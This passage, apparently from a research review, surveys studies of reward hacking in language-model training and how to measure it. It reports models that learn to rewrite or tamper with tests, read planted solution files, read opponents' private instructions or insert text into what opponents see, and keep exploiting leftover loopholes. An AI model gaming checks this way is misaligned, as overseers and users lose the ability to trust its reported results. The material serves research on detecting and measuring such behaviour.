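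A model can also learn the exploit during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with number puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. Its proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and its true reward depends on whether its answer solves the original puzzle.

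To prepare the fine-tuning data, the researchers had a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini found no solution, it occasionally cheated without being prompted to. Because the filter used the same flawed test, it did not remove these exploits, which made up about 1.2% of the remaining examples, or fewer than 200.

Khalifa and colleagues then compared eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test, and the other six got better at the puzzles. Fine-tuning on the contaminated examples before reinforcement learning changed the outcome for several of the six. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started reinforcement learning with hack rates near zero and reached 80% to 90% during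 training. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero despite fine-tuning on the same examples, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B's hack rate may have stayed low because its earlier training was different, but they did not test this.

When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on the same data with the exploits removed and then put through the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78. So the few contaminated examples, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused this model's collapse.

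Another experiment fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. All three models were slowest to start hacking when 5% of the examples were exploits. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hack rate of about 80% with all three sets. With 5% exploits, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, compared with 45% to 52% for these two models with 10% or 20% exploits.

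Khalifa and colleagues attribute these differences to the proportion of exploits alone, but because the set's size was fixed, the number of exploits also varied (100, 200 or 400). Comparing these results with their first experiment gives better evidence that proportion matters. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on 15,599 examples that included nearly 200 exploits, but reached about 80% after training on 2,000 that included 100. The total amount of fine-tuning also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proportion either.

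True reward fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as they began to hack, but it levelled off around the start of hacking in the two models that had found an exploit through reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning also influenced which exploit a model used. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always tampered with the test, as o4-mini had done, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, changed the puzzle to one it could solve.

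An early success can lead to more hacking even without an update to the policy. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports on trained models that played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to reach the hidden answer. Three models often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Some of this pattern may reflect differences between runs that existed from the start.

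### Whether honest work improves fast enough

The two-strategy model has so far kept s fixed, but training also improves honest attempts. Task success, (1 − p)s, rises as long as the proportional growth rate of s is greater than ηp(1 − s). With s = 0.35, this threshold is 0.0065η when the exploit's share is 1% and 0.325η when it is 50%. Task success can therefore rise early in training and fall later, even if s never stops improving. Progress in s is also likely to slow as p grows, because the policy makes fewer honest attempts to learn from.

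At the other extreme, training might reinforce correct answers just as easily as exploits, since both earn a reward of 1. If each update multiplies an output's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the total to 1, exploits and correct answers grow by the same factor while wrong answers disappear. A policy that starts with 1% exploits and 35% correct answers would end with about 3% exploits and 97% correct answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this case as a baseline, in which the trained policy keeps the base policy's ratio of exploits to correct answers.

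The difference between 97% success and less than 1% is due to how easily the policy can learn to be correct. An exploit is often easier to learn, because the same trick may work on thousands of problems while each problem needs its own solution.

Li and colleagues trained a very small network on 64 single-digit multiplications, with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. They kept the checker's error rate constant and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. In the base policy, about 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong.

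When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share averaged 16.0%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and the median was below the base level. At three times the learning rate, the share for the common wrong answer rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average.

This happens because one network answers all the problems, so an update on one problem also changes the answers to others. When a problem's checker rejects a wrong answer, that answer becomes less likely on every problem, and when a checker accepts it, it becomes more likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared the answer no longer mattered. The two-strategy model leaves this effect out, since its exploit passes on every problem. Li and colleagues suggest that the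 effect may explain why some studies find that trained language models merely inherit exploits while others find that training amplifies them. They have not tested this on language models.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for proxy reward to rise while correctness falls. Let A be the share of outputs that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are exploits. If the checker accepts every correct output, the share of correct outputs is A(1 − q). It falls when

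A × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of A).

The left side is the correct work lost as exploits make up more of the accepted outputs, and the right side is the correct work gained as the checker accepts more outputs overall. In the two-strategy model with fixed s, the left side is always larger.

Moya and colleagues also separate two influences on q. The first always favours exploits, because each update draws on the accepted outputs and reinforces exploiting more when more of those outputs are exploits. The second can work in either direction, because whatever makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also raise or lower the probability of exploits relative to correct answers. Growth in q can therefore reinforce itself, but it does not have to.

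In simulations of simple one-step decisions, the change in correctness depended on what share of the accepted outputs were exploits at the start. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell. At 10%, correctness and proxy reward both improved over the recorded period.

Moya and colleagues found a much larger loss in a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Its task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker read only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere, so copying it was an exploit. Fine-tuning used 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. About half would have been correct if reinforcement learning had preserved the 1:1 ratio of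 correct answers to exploits. Copying a hint is probably much easier to learn than applying every rule without a mistake.

### Hard problems and scarce honest reward

The two-strategy model predicts that exploits spread faster when honest work rarely earns a reward. Wu and Tang (2026) tested this directly in *From Rebound to Remedy* by training two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard coding problems. They gave the models write access to the test code but did not suggest using it.

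Both models went through three phases. For about ten steps, they often rewrote the tests, but most attempts failed because the new tests still contained checks that the models' own programs could not pass. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success because the problems were so hard. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully, and soon did so most of the time. All five repetitions for each model showed this pattern.

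The two-strategy model explains this sequence if the exploit passes with probability e instead of always. The exploit's growth rate then becomes ηp(1 − p)(e − s), so training favors whichever strategy passes more often. The first rewrites mostly failed, so training moved away from them, but the models later found a version that worked.

To test whether the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward, Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini-instruct then solved problems honestly throughout training, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking. In another test, they limited how many correct programs could count towards each update, using limits from 50 down to 10. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and made hacking take over sooner. The second test is stronger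 evidence because the limit changed only how much correct work training could reinforce, while easy and hard problems may differ in other ways.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found a similar effect with Qwen3-4B. On an easier set of coding problems, 60% of training runs ended in reward hacking, compared with 100% on a hard set, and the hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

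Easier problems do not help against every kind of exploit. In other experiments, Prime Intellect rewarded a short text partly for following stated writing rules and partly for containing the word "silver", which the prompt did not mention. When a text had to follow every rule to get any credit for the rules, the model almost never succeeded, and half of its texts contained "silver" by step 38. When following one easy rule was enough for full credit, the model earned that credit from the start, and "silver" appeared in half of the texts by step 47 or 51. "Silver" took longest to reach half of the texts, 58 and 77 steps, when the model could gradually earn more credit by following more rules. Prime Intellect gives only one figure for each condition, so the smaller differences may be chance.

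In the two-strategy model, the exploit replaces honest work and earns the same reward as a correct answer, so it has no advantage when honest work always passes. The very easy condition didn't fit this pattern because "silver" earned a bonus on top of the task reward. Once every text got full marks for the rules, the bonus was the only remaining difference in reward, so training could reinforce nothing else.

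The order of the problems also matters. Deng and colleagues found that training on easy problems first and harder ones later led to an earlier onset of exploitation than many other orders. They suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when the policy has already found an exploit and writes few correct programs that could compete with it.

### A takeover measured step by step

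*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tracked the shift from task to exploit in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, as it trained on 3,200 programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set with three known loopholes. The gold reward came from the complete tests.

The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Beigi and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the gold tests. Under this definition, the hack rate approached 0.65 by the end of training.

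The two-strategy model predicts this rise and fall in gold performance if honest work improves early and exploits spread later. But sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues defined as a hack rate of at least 0.25 in two consecutive evaluations, began only at about step 164, some 60 steps after gold performance peaked. Before then, programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones had become more common. Part of the early decline therefore probably came from narrow solutions that were neither fully honest successes nor outright exploits.

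#### What the model knew about the proxy

Beigi and colleagues also tested when the model learned about the gap between the proxy and the task. At regular points in training, they showed it the same problems and candidate programs and asked whether each program solved its problem, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and whether there was a specific way for it to pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the answers.

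The model's scores crossed a fixed threshold at about step 27 for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting test results, and step 103 for explaining an exploit. Sustained hacking began about 60 steps after that. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of exploiting programs as correct solutions and 11% as wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and 74% as wrong.

The third question asks directly about a loophole, so the answers measure what the model can explain when prompted and do not establish that it uses this knowledge when it writes programs. Beigi and colleagues tested for a causal link by removing patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the three kinds of knowledge. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without a flawed checker fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But ordinary failures also increased,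 so the removal did not simply turn exploits into correct programs.

#### Forecasting the takeover

The same three questions gave an early warning of sustained hacking. Beigi and colleagues calculated the share of known exploits for which the model scored highly on all three. This share passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

The combined score also added information beyond the current hack rate. Saved versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high combined score reached a hack rate of 37% after 20 more steps. Versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached 25%. A low hack rate is therefore weak evidence that a training run is safe. The method needs examples of the exploits in advance, so it may give no warning of a loophole that nobody has found.

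Deng and colleagues forecast the onset of hacking without questioning the model. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of Qwen3-0.6B, then used it to predict the onset in eight new set-ups with the larger Qwen3-4B. The simulator tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other outputs on each problem, including how reinforcement on one problem affects the rest. Its estimates of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs of each new set-up. This approach also depends on detecting hacks, both in the earlier runs and in outputs sampled from the new policy before training.

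#### Switching the reward

At about step 180, when the hack rate was around 0.40, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. In each of three copies, they closed two of the three loopholes. Hacking moved to the third, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks 60 steps later. The model got better at explaining the remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before it used that exploit more.

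Another copy trained on the gold reward. Its hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and later to 0.03, and its share of fully correct solutions recovered towards 0.49. Its combined knowledge score, however, stayed at about 0.73. Only training on random rewards lowered this score substantially, to about 0.15.

After 80 steps on the gold reward, the researchers switched back to the flawed tests. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. Some of this speed would be expected even if the model had kept no special knowledge of the proxy, because 3% of its outputs still used the exploit, so it did not have to discover it again. The unchanged knowledge score suggests that the model also still understood the loopholes while it was rarely using them.

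## How the loss in task performance is measured

Training logs usually record only the proxy reward, which does not measure whether the policy is doing the task. Moya and colleagues illustrated this by applying two standards of correctness to one simulated training run, with the same policy and proxy scores. The run contained no reward hacking when every response the checker accepted counted as correct, but it did when only the actually correct responses counted.

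Experimenters need to report the proxy and gold rewards separately, because the gap between them doesn't show how well the policy performed the task. A gap of 0.5 could mean a proxy reward of 1.0 and a gold reward of 0.5, or a proxy reward of 0.5 and a gold reward of 0. Wahi also recommends publishing both rewards, whatever other measures a study uses.

### Eight measures applied to one example

The numbers in this table are invented. A policy attempts 100 programming tasks, and the proxy is a flawed set of tests that every real solution passes.

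| Invented example | Pass the proxy | Really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40 | 38 |
| Partway through training | 60 | 50 |
| After training | 90 | 15 |
| Exact-reward control, after training | not measured | 60 |

Let P be the share of outputs that the proxy accepts, G the share that the gold measurement accepts, and H the share that the proxy accepts but the gold measurement rejects. P₀ and G₀ are the values of P and G for the base policy.

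| Measure | Formula | Value after training |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gap | P − G | 0.75 |
| Growth of the gap since the base policy | (P − G) − (P₀ − G₀) | 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73 |
| Hack rate | H | 75% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are false | H / P | 75/90 = 83% |
| Fall from the starting level | G₀ − G | 23 points |
| Fall from the peak | highest G − G | 35 points |
| Shortfall against the control | control's G − G | 45 points |
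| Share of training seeds that hack | hacking runs / all runs | needs several runs |

The gap equals the hack rate here only because the proxy never rejects a real solution. In general, the gap is the hack rate minus the share of outputs that the proxy wrongly rejects. If a checker wrongly passes 10 programs in 100 and wrongly fails another 10, the gap is zero even though the hack rate is 10%.

Measuring the growth of the gap subtracts any error the proxy already made on the base policy's outputs. But the gap can grow even when task performance improves. If the trained policy had passed 90 tasks and solved 50, the gap would have grown from 0.02 to 0.40, although the trained policy solved 12 more tasks than the base policy.

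The hack rate is also a poor measure of how much real task performance was lost. In the example, the hack rate rose by 73 points, but the rate of real solutions fell by only 23. The other 50 points match a drop in outright failures, from 60 to 10.

The share of accepted outputs that are false is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a pass. It rose from 5% to 83%. However, it doesn't measure how common passes are. A policy that passes only two tasks in 100, both by cheating, has a false share of 100% but a hack rate of 2%.

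*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the "newly rewarded failure rate", which is the share of hacks among outputs that the proxy scores higher than the starting model's output for the same input. In the example, suppose the 40 tasks that passed before training still pass and include all 15 real solutions. The outputs for the 50 newly passing tasks are then all hacks, so the rate is 100%. When this rate exceeds the overall hack rate, the gains in proxy reward come disproportionately from hacks.

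### How the choice of baseline changes the result

The final policy solves 15 tasks in every comparison, but the reported loss is 23, 35 or 45 points, depending on whether it is measured from the starting level, the peak or the control. The fall from the starting level shows whether training made the system worse. The fall from the peak shows how much performance stopping at the peak would have preserved. The shortfall against the control estimates how much performance was lost because of the proxy's flaws.

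One of these baselines can also show a loss where another shows none, as happened with the arithmetic model whose checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly".

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. Only 124,416 combinations exist, so a computer can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation cites).

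One proxy checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize citing irrelevant ones. Late in training, the model cited eight features in a case where three determined the decision. This explanation received full credit from the proxy, but its precision of 3/8 and recall of 1 give a true reward of about 0.55. A second proxy checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision.

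| Reward used in training | True reward after training | Change from the start (0.731) | Shortfall against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward (control) | 0.871 | +0.140 | none |
| Cited features settle the decision | 0.667 | −0.064 | 0.204 |
| Stated decision is right | 0.714 | −0.017 | 0.157 |

The task performance of the model trained on the stated decision fell slightly from its starting level, by an amount within the margin of error. Compared with the control, however, the model missed all of an available improvement. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so the model could learn nothing from the scores in 137 of the 150 training steps. Because this shortfall arose without an exploit, a shortfall alone does not prove reward hacking.

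The control result is also uncertain. The two control runs ended at 0.838 and 0.905, a difference about as large as the sufficiency run's total fall from its starting value. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment with other models and training set-ups, the shortfall was positive in all ten runs and exceeded two standard errors in seven, but its size varied. Controls are unavailable for many practical tasks, because a developer who could train on the gold reward would have little reason to use a proxy.

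The winner's curse also inflates the measured fall from the peak, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of solving each task throughout training, and an experimenter tests it at ten points, each time on 100 new tasks. On average, the best score will be about 8 percentage points above the last one, even though the policy has not got worse. Re-measuring the peak on a separate set of tasks removes this bias.

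#### When repeated runs end differently

An average over several runs can also hide a loss in some of them. If half of the runs in the invented example ended with 15 solved tasks and half with 60, the average would be 37.5, almost the starting level. Wong and colleagues therefore repeat each experiment with ten random seeds, which change the order of the training data, and report the share of runs that hack. They count a run as hacking if exploits outnumber correct responses or if the share of correct responses drops below half the base model's.

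This measure records only whether a run crosses the threshold, not by how much. A run with 34% exploits and 35% correct answers does not count as hacking, while one with 36% exploits does. Ten seeds also give only a rough estimate of how likely a run is to hack. If six of the ten hack, the 95% confidence interval for that probability is about 26% to 88%.

Wong and colleagues also measure performance after disabling the loophole, so that an exploit no longer earns a pass. They compare this performance with that of the untrained model and of a model trained without the loophole. A policy that scores low may still be able to do the task but keep trying the exploit. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, real performance recovered once training switched to the gold reward.

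### Where gold measurements come from

For code, the gold measurement is usually a set of hidden tests not used in training. These tests can be incomplete too. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Rajan, which found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, accept an incorrect fix.

Such errors can hide much of the loss. If the hidden tests in the invented example accepted one in five wrong solutions, the trained policy would appear to solve 30 tasks instead of 15. The measured hack rate would be 60%, and the measured drop in performance since the start of training would shrink from 23 points to about 8. Hidden tests can also be so strict that they reject valid solutions, which inflates the measured hack rate.

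When a task has no tests, a larger reward model or a stronger AI judge can provide the gold score. It can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, but its score is only that model's estimate of quality. If it and the proxy both score long answers too highly, padding will raise both scores and the policy will wrongly appear to have improved.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini as the judge for its proxy reward. It uses the larger GPT-5 for some parts of the true reward, but keeps GPT-5-mini for the parts that must be directly comparable with the proxy, so that a change of judge can't by itself create a gap between the two rewards. In one task, which needs no judge for either reward, the model answers multiple-choice questions, some of which come with a hint. The proxy rewards the hinted answer, while the true reward is always based on the correct one.

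Experimenters can test an AI grader before relying on it to measure real task performance. *RubricRobustness* does this by taking answers the grader has already scored and reversing statements, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text. If the grader's scores barely change, it is a poor measure of real performance.

Human reviewers can notice failures that nobody wrote a test for, but their time is expensive and appearances can fool them, as when a robot hand only seemed to grasp its object. Exact computation avoids errors of judgement, but it works only for tasks simple enough to calculate, and it measures only what the experimenters defined. In the access-control experiment, it shows which features determined a decision, but not whether a reader would find the explanation helpful.

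### Detectors and evaluator stress tests

Because human review is slow, some researchers use a small set of human labels to validate an automatic detector. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, collected 15,247 episodes (complete attempts at a task) from 15 environments that included Atari games and simulated robots. Five experts agreed on each environment's real objective over three rounds of ratings. Three experts then labelled 2,156 episodes as hacking or not. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

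Six detectors checked for different signs of hacking, such as sudden jumps in reward or an unusual ratio of proxy to true reward. Together they flagged 81.7% of the hacking episodes (recall), and the experts also labeled 78.4% of the flagged episodes as hacking (precision).

Shihab and colleagues later revised the paper as *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, which appeared in the Findings of the ACL in 2026. An evaluator stress test changes features of an output that should not affect its quality and checks whether the score changes too. For example, if new formatting raises an answer's score while its content stays the same, the evaluator is rewarding the formatting. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward models that score individual reasoning steps, by changing the structure of the reasoning while preserving the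 final answer.

The revised paper reports the same precision and recall in reinforcement learning as the first version did for its six detectors, so it is hard to tell how much the stress test contributes to these results.

Precision also depends on how common hacking is. If 20% of the labelled episodes were hacks, the reported figures would imply that the detectors wrongly flag about 5.6% of honest episodes. In a system that hacks only 1% of the time, the same detectors would flag about 6.4% of episodes, and most of those flags would be false alarms. Some of the original detectors also take the true reward as an input, so they cannot replace a gold measurement.

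### Exploits planted on purpose

An experimenter can plant known exploits and record their use instead of searching for unknown ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026) does this in 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and negotiation games. The model can browse a simulated file system that contains up to two kinds of planted exploit. In single-player games, these are a file with the solution and a bug in the game's source code. In two-player games, the model can read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. Software flags each exploit, so the measurement needs no human or AI judge.

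The researchers tested 12 language models. Each model played five series of three games in every environment. The hack rate is the share of series with at least one exploit.

| Planted exploit | Average hack rate |
|---|---|
| Solution file | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game | 34.8% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| Inserting text for the opponent | 3.8% |
| Average of the four | 17.2% |

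These rates depend on the length of the series. A model with an independent 10% chance of hacking in each game would have a hack rate of 27% over three games and 65% over ten.

The benchmark also reports a hack-free win rate, the share of games won among those without a hack, which averaged 52.1%. This rate can overstate how well a model plays without hacking. Models tended to hack more on harder games, so the remaining games are probably easier than average.

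Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 realistic command-line and coding tasks. They added a folder containing each task's reference solution and tests, and software that records any access to them. Five models attempted every task under five instructions, giving 2,225 runs. Of the 2,183 that finished, 359 (16.4%) triggered a flag.

That total combines very different conditions. With no added instruction, the models accessed the planted files in 36% of runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 26%, and an explicit ban on reading the folder reduced it to 4%.

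Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound, because a model may use an exploit that they did not plant. The rates are a lower bound only if every recorded access is a hack. They say a note in the folder indicates that the model should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only describes the folder's contents. In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user that it had done so and offered to redo the work without them. In the text games, too, a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

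Planted exploits show how often a finished model cheats when it can. To show that training on a proxy caused the cheating or made the model worse at the task, researchers still need to compare the model with an earlier version or a control.

### Comparing results across benchmarks

A proxy gap is measured in the units of its benchmark. Osei's robot had a gap of 4 units of dirt, while the model that padded its explanations had a gap of 0.27 on a different scale, so neither gap is meaningfully larger than the other. Even in a single experiment, multiplying the proxy by ten would change the gap without changing any behaviour. Wahi therefore advises against comparing gaps from unrelated benchmarks without calibration.

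Dividing the shortfall by the control's improvement over the base policy removes the units. The ratio is 45/22, or about 2.0, in the invented example and 0.204/0.140, or about 1.5, for the sufficiency proxy. A value above 1 means the policy ended below its starting level. The ratio becomes unstable when the control barely improves, and it doesn't reflect how much the task matters.

A model's hack rate depends on the test used to measure it. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the stated task and a model can pass only by cheating, all four hacked 78% to 100% of the time. On EvilGenie, another test of hacking in coding, none hacked more than 2% of the time. The models' ranking by hack rate also differed between benchmarks.

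*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against pooling such rates into one figure. It recommends that each report state what counts as one case, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, how the researchers decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues after the loophole is closed.

### When a loss is catastrophic

None of these measures distinguishes a disappointing system from a disastrous one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale with two reference points. The baseline value, V∅, is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, these events are a random sequence of states that is independent of the true reward and has the simplest distribution, meaning the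 one that the shortest computer program can describe.

Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1 (not the learning rate used earlier), if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

The definition applies when the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. At η = 0, the outcome is no better than it would be without the agent. At η = 1, the agent has undone all the benefits that the baseline has over an arbitrary world.

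One numerical example uses a grid of 48 by 48 cells with one desirable and one undesirable location, placed at random. Past human effort has brought the world close to the desirable location, and without an agent people would keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because an arbitrary position is as likely to be near the undesirable location as the desirable one. An agent that achieves 3.9, halfway between these values, is therefore catastrophic to degree 0.5.

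Marklund and colleagues chose these reference points because the usual ones don't suit this purpose. An agent can fall far short of the best possible performance and still be useful. The worst possible performance would come from an agent that deliberately seeks what people hate, whereas the main concern is an agent that causes damage while pursuing something else. In the building game Minecraft, for example, a uniformly random world would almost certainly contain nothing of a city that players had spent years building, but it would also be very unlikely to contain a city designed to horrify them. Comparing an agent with a single reference policy can show that its performance is worse, but provides no scale for how much worse.

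The definition is more useful for theory than for measuring a particular training run. The orthogonal value depends on the programming language used to define simplicity, although this is expected to matter little for common languages. The values are also averaged over the designer's uncertainty about the world and their own preferences, so they describe a way of designing agents rather than a single trained policy.

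The baseline value does matter, however, for judging whether the system is worse than having none, which a comparison with the base policy cannot show. Suppose that in the invented example nobody would solve the 100 tasks without the policy, each real solution is worth 1, and each false solution that passes subtracts c. The trained policy is then worth 15 − 75c, so it does net harm if the harm from a false solution is more than a fifth of the value of a real one.

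## Learned reward models and the point where quality turns down

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the foundational measurement of overoptimisation against learned reward models. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a large reward model in place of people. Several later studies reuse their design or formulas.

### A large reward model in place of people

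The gold reward was the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The model came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

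They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both proxy and gold reward. On average, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. The fall happened because the proxies had learned the gold model's preferences imperfectly from a limited sample. Careless or inconsistent raters cannot explain it, because the labels never contradicted the gold model.

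A reward model learns whatever features predict preference in its training data, and some of these are poor guides elsewhere. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data where longer answers are always better, which may keep rewarding length even when more text no longer helps. Optimisation then produces these overlong answers. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to such outputs, which differ from anything the reward model saw in training, because independent, normally distributed noise slows the rise in gold reward but cannot reverse it.

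### The two curves

Gao and colleagues express gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For small changes in probabilities, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d is roughly proportional to the change. For example, if a policy has two equally likely outputs, shifting their probabilities to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.020 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Doubling the shift, to 70% and 30%, gives 0.082 nats, about four times as much.

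With the base policy's gold reward set to 0, these formulas fitted the measurements:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α governs the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where gold reward is α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. Take the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2:

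| d | KL divergence (nats) | Draws (n) | Gold reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at 147 draws, and someone who draws 22,000 responses does no better than someone who draws six. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million draws, because the divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is where the peak lies, not how high it is.)

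For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. It reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1),

where gold reward equals β times d. The gain disappears at d = e^(α/β), which is e, or about 2.72, times as far out. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, gold reward peaks at 0.82 when d is 2.72 (7.4 nats) and returns to zero when d is 7.39 (54.6 nats).

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying different forms on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. They acknowledge that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted gold reward well up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats.

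Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak in gold reward and to pass it. Each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much two methods have optimised. The methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and later reached a higher gold peak.

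### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave better results. In the fits for reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Even a modest fall in β can shift the peak a lot, because β is in the exponent of the formula for the peak. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from 7.4 to 54.6 nats and raises its height from 0.82 to 1.48.

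More data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons scored 0.686 on a measure of prediction error, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same data scored 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons scored 0.655. Larger reward models did not cross the threshold much earlier than small ones. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues suspect the finding may be specific to their set-up. They also found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

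"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same reward model, and found that policy size made less difference than expected. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

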